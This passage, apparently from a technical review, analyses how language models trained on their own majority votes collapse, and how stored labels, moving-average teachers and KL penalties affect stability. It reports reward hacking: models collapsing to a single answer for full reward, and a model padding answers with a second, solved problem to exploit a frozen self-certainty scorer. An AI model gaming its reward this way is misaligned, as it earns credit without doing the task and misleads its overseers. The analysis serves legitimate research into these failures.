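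Language models also have no predictor, and BYOL collapsed without one despite its slow target. If the comparison held exactly, a moving-average teacher would fail on language models too. But BYOL started from random weights and trained for 300 passes over the data in these experiments, while a language model can already answer many questions correctly and usually trains for a few passes. The image experiments suggest methods to try, but those methods still need to be tested on language models.

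### Why stored votes should prevent single-answer collapse

With stored labels, a model no longer gets a high reward for giving the same answer to every problem. If 2% of the stored labels are 1, a model that always answers 1 gets an average reward of 0.02, whereas it would get a reward of 1 if the labels came from the current model's votes.

Stored labels also change what happens long before that point. In Ding's model with two possible answers, votes from the current model amplify a small shift common to all problems while the model is undecided. A stored label pushes the model toward that label with strength p(1 − p), whichever answer is currently ahead. In the earlier example, the model gives + with probability 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the rest. If the leading answers are stored as labels, adding 0.1 to every logit changes the push from 0.240 to 0.235 on problems labeled +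 and from −0.240 to −0.244 on problems labeled −. The average is about −0.005, so the shift shrinks, whereas with current votes the average was +0.011 and the shift grew.

The same is true at every level of confidence, provided each problem starts on its label's side. In this extension of Ding's equations, stored labels remove the unstable window, while a KL penalty needs a β of about 1/2 to do so.

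A moving-average teacher gives a weaker guarantee. Its votes oppose a new shift at first but begin to reinforce it as the teacher absorbs it. In the same equations, a shared shift can still grow while the problems are undecided, though the teacher's delay limits how fast. The slower growth may give the model time to become confident about individual problems first.

### Votes stored once

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had collapsed under SRT, on fixed labels taken from its own votes before training. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of SRT with updated labels. They conclude that updating the labels may bring little benefit and can make training unstable.

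The paper reports no change to its usual KL coefficient for this run, so both runs presumably had the same penalty to the initial model and differed only in where the labels came from. If so, this is a fairly direct comparison of the two kinds of anchor. The penalty alone didn't prevent the collapse, but fixing the labels as well did, at least for the length of the run. However, the evidence is a single comparison of training curves, and no run used stored labels without the penalty.

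Fixed labels don't prevent every kind of failure. He et al. also fixed the labels in the experiment where 1,024 updates reduced accuracy to zero, but they fixed the responses too, so the model never generated new ones that the reward could correct. In the stored-label run, the model kept generating new responses, and those that no longer matched the label received no reward.

### A teacher that follows slowly

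Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested a moving-average teacher on language models. A second copy of the model answers each problem eight times, and the majority answer becomes the label for the model in training. The copy's weights are then moved slightly towards those of the model in training. To avoid storing a third model, they also use the copy as the reference for the KL penalty, with β = 0.001. Because the copy changes during training, the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

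The teacher keeps 99% of its old weights per step at first and 99.99% at the end, with a cosine curve in between. Assuming one update per training step, these settings determine what the teacher consists of after 300 steps:

| Source of the teacher's weights | Share |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 22% |
| Trained model, steps 1 to 100 | 33% |
| Trained model, steps 101 to 200 | 36% |
| Trained model, steps 201 to 300 | 9% |

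More than a fifth of the teacher is still the initial model, and the teacher changes very little in the last third of the run. If the same schedule were stretched over 1,200 steps, the length of the long SRT run, the initial model's share would fall below 1% by the end. Zhang and colleagues trained for at most about 330 steps, so their results don't show whether the teacher would stay reliable that long.

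In those runs on DAPO-14k, the roughly 14,100 English problems in DAPO, the accuracy of labels from the current model rose briefly and then fell to near zero. Labels from a teacher that was never updated stayed at about 25% accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base. Labels from the moving-average teacher became steadily more accurate.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks (MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024), calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

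| Model and training set | Before training | Votes from current model | Frozen teacher | Moving-average teacher | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 31.2 | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 29.8 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 31.2 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 29.8 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

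The scores in the column for votes from the current model are surprisingly high for a method that collapses, probably because they come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. Zhang and colleagues confirm this for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, where the model scored 73.4% on MATH500 before the collapse and 2.8% after it. On this reading, a frozen teacher does about as well as training on the current model's votes and stopping before the collapse, or slightly better. This agrees with the stored-label result from Shafayat and colleagues.

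The moving-average teacher beat the frozen one by 1.3 to 2.8 points. When the benchmarks for code, instruction following and general knowledge are included, it scored higher in 29 of 32 comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be noise, but their direction is consistent.

This ablation freezes both the teacher and the reference for the KL penalty, because the same copy of the model serves as both. With β at 0.001, the penalty probably accounts for little of the difference. Using separate copies would distinguish the two effects but use more memory.

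The collapse in these experiments also looked different from the gibberish in the SRT run. In one printed example, the model trained on its own votes works through a fraction correctly, calculates 109 + 33 = 142, and then states that the answer is 0. After the collapse, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro had fallen only from 51.1% to 50.2%. Under the entropy and self-certainty rewards, it fell below 30%.

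Zhang and colleagues suggest that the voting model exploited only the boxed answer and left most of its reasoning intact. A KL penalty does little to prevent such a failure, since the initial model might still have written most of the text. All the methods used the same training setup, so the collapsed runs presumably had a penalty with β between 0.001 and 0.005.

### Rephrased questions

A second version of Co-rewarding has no separate teacher. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, rewrites each problem with a different setting but the same answer. The model in training answers both wordings, and the vote on each becomes the label for the other. A mistake that depends on one wording may then earn no reward, because its label comes from the other wording.

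But a model that answers 1 to everything gives the same answer to any two wordings of a question, so single-answer collapse still earns the full reward. This version was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Its KL coefficient was 0.005, five times that of the version with the moving-average teacher, which was stable on both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that rewriting changed the MATH problems more. They had a large language model rate the wording, and its scores for sentence complexity rose by 9% on MATH and 4% on DAPO-14k after rewriting. The DAPO problems are also harder, and with only two datasets it is hard to separate the two explanations.

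Much of the benefit on MATH came from having more problems to train on. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.6% with ordinary votes on the original problems, 59.8% with ordinary votes on both wordings, and 60.3% when votes on each wording were used as labels for the other. Training on both wordings without swapping labels therefore gave about two thirds of the gain. Adding rephrased questions to the moving-average teacher made almost no difference on DAPO-14k, where the average stayed at 61.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base and went from 39.0% to 38.9% for the Llama model.

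Using several models can also make the labels less dependent on the current model. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a method that estimates rewards with an ensemble and selects training examples based on disagreement between its members. An ensemble can correct mistakes that only some of its members make, but if they were all trained from the same initial model, they may share many of its errors.

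### When the frozen model grades the text

For confidence rewards, freezing had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues compared training on self-certainty scores from a frozen model with training on scores from the current model. Training with current scores stayed stable, but the model trained with the frozen scorer learned to exploit it by adding a second, solved problem to its answers. It found this exploit in about 100 updates. Each update used 224 responses, or 32 problems at the usual seven responses each, so this took only about 3,200 problems, less than half of the MATH training set.

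The results differ because the frozen model does a different job in each case. A frozen teacher that votes takes only the problem as input and produces one answer. The student can't change that answer or earn a reward above 1 for matching it. BYOL's target network is similar, since its output doesn't depend on the student's. A frozen confidence scorer takes the student's text as input, so the student can raise its score by searching for text that the fixed scoring function happens to rate highly.

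Padding works because it raises the average self-certainty. Suppose the base model's self-certainty averages 15 on the tokens of a real solution and 20 on those of a simple, familiar one. Adding an equally long familiar solution raises the average to 17.5. With a frozen scorer, that advantage never goes away. If the current model does the scoring, training also makes it more certain about its real solutions, so the advantage may shrink. Zhao and colleagues attribute the stability to the reward changing along with the model, but they did not test whether padding loses its advantage in this way.

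A KL penalty would barely discourage the padding. If the base model goes on to a second problem in one answer out of a thousand, a trained model that always does so adds about 6.9 nats of divergence. At β = 0.005, that is a penalty of only 0.035, compared with a gain of 2.5 in self-certainty.

Scoring with the current model isn't a lasting solution either, because Joarder and colleagues saw that reward fail in longer runs. Zhao and colleagues expect that larger-scale training will need periodic updates to the scorer or a mix of frozen and current scoring. A slowly changing scorer would correspond to a moving-average teacher, but the student could still adapt its text to the scorer.

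### The limit set by old votes

A model that learns to match every stored label will have the same accuracy on the training problems as the labels. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, with eight votes per problem, that accuracy would be about 25%.

Accuracy on other problems can go higher, as it did in the run on 32 problems with wrong majorities. BYOL's student also became far better than its random target. But these gains come mostly early in training, and repeated passes over the same labels give the model more chances to learn the individual errors.

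An old label does the most harm on a problem that the model has since learned to solve. Suppose seven of eight responses are now correct and the eighth gives the wrong answer that won the earlier vote. GRPO assigns the wrong response an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38. A new vote among the current responses would reverse the signs. If none of the eight responses gives the old answer, every reward is zero and the problem contributes no reward gradient. If the model still gives the old answer 5% of the time, that answer appears in about a third of the groups of eight, and GRPO strongly reinforces it each time.

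In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the initial model's labels were almost as accurate as current votes but produced a much smaller useful update. This may be partly because a current vote always matches at least one response in the group, while a label from the initial model may match none or only a rare mistake.

The results on DAPO-14k give a rough idea of how much improvement is lost by training on old votes. GSM8K distorts the comparison for Qwen3-8B-Base because much of the model's gain there probably came from formatting. Before training, it scored only 27.8% on this grade-school test but 72.4% on the harder MATH500. On the other three benchmarks, the frozen teacher gave 64% of the improvement that true labels gave, the moving-average teacher 72%, and votes from the current model 56% before they collapsed. A frozen source kept most of the improvement available without an answer key,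 and updating it slowly added a little more.

These figures come from one model and one training set, and the right choice probably depends on the length of the run. A longer run lets the model improve further beyond its initial votes, so it can gain more from better labels, but it also gives an updated teacher more time to pick up the student's errors.

### Refreshing the labels or resetting the reference

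A program can also keep the labels fixed for one round of training and then take a new vote, as in the self-play system that Wei and colleagues built. In each round, the solver answers newly generated questions several times, and the program stores the majority answers as labels. The solver then trains on separate responses to the same questions while those labels stay fixed.

Within a round, changes in the solver can't alter its labels, but errors can still pass from one round to the next through the updated solver. Wei and colleagues filter out questions with close votes, which helps because another sample of responses could give those questions a different label. Their results don't isolate the effect of refreshing the votes, since the questions also change every round.

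How much refreshing the labels helps depends on how the model has trained since the last vote. If it trained on a wrong label until nearly all its responses matched that label, a new vote will return the same label. If it trained on the problem only once or twice and improved through training on other problems, the new vote may be right, as some were after the short run in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Refreshing therefore seems most useful before the model has made many passes over the labels.

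Resetting the reference model for the KL penalty, as the iterative version of GRPO does, is a separate choice from freezing the source of the labels. A reset removes the penalty for all the drift so far, so the model can move further from the initial model. This can be useful when the reward comes from an answer key, because the reward stays accurate. When a model trains on its own votes, resets only weaken the penalty, as the single-problem theory predicts. When it trains on stored labels, resets let it match the labels more closely, including the wrong ones.

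The moving-average teacher in Co-rewarding gradually updates both the labels and the reference model for the KL penalty. Runs with this teacher stayed stable for about 300 steps on DAPO-14k, even though the penalty pulled towards a model that was itself moving away from the initial model. On the same problems, the version with rephrased questions collapsed with a KL penalty five times as strong.
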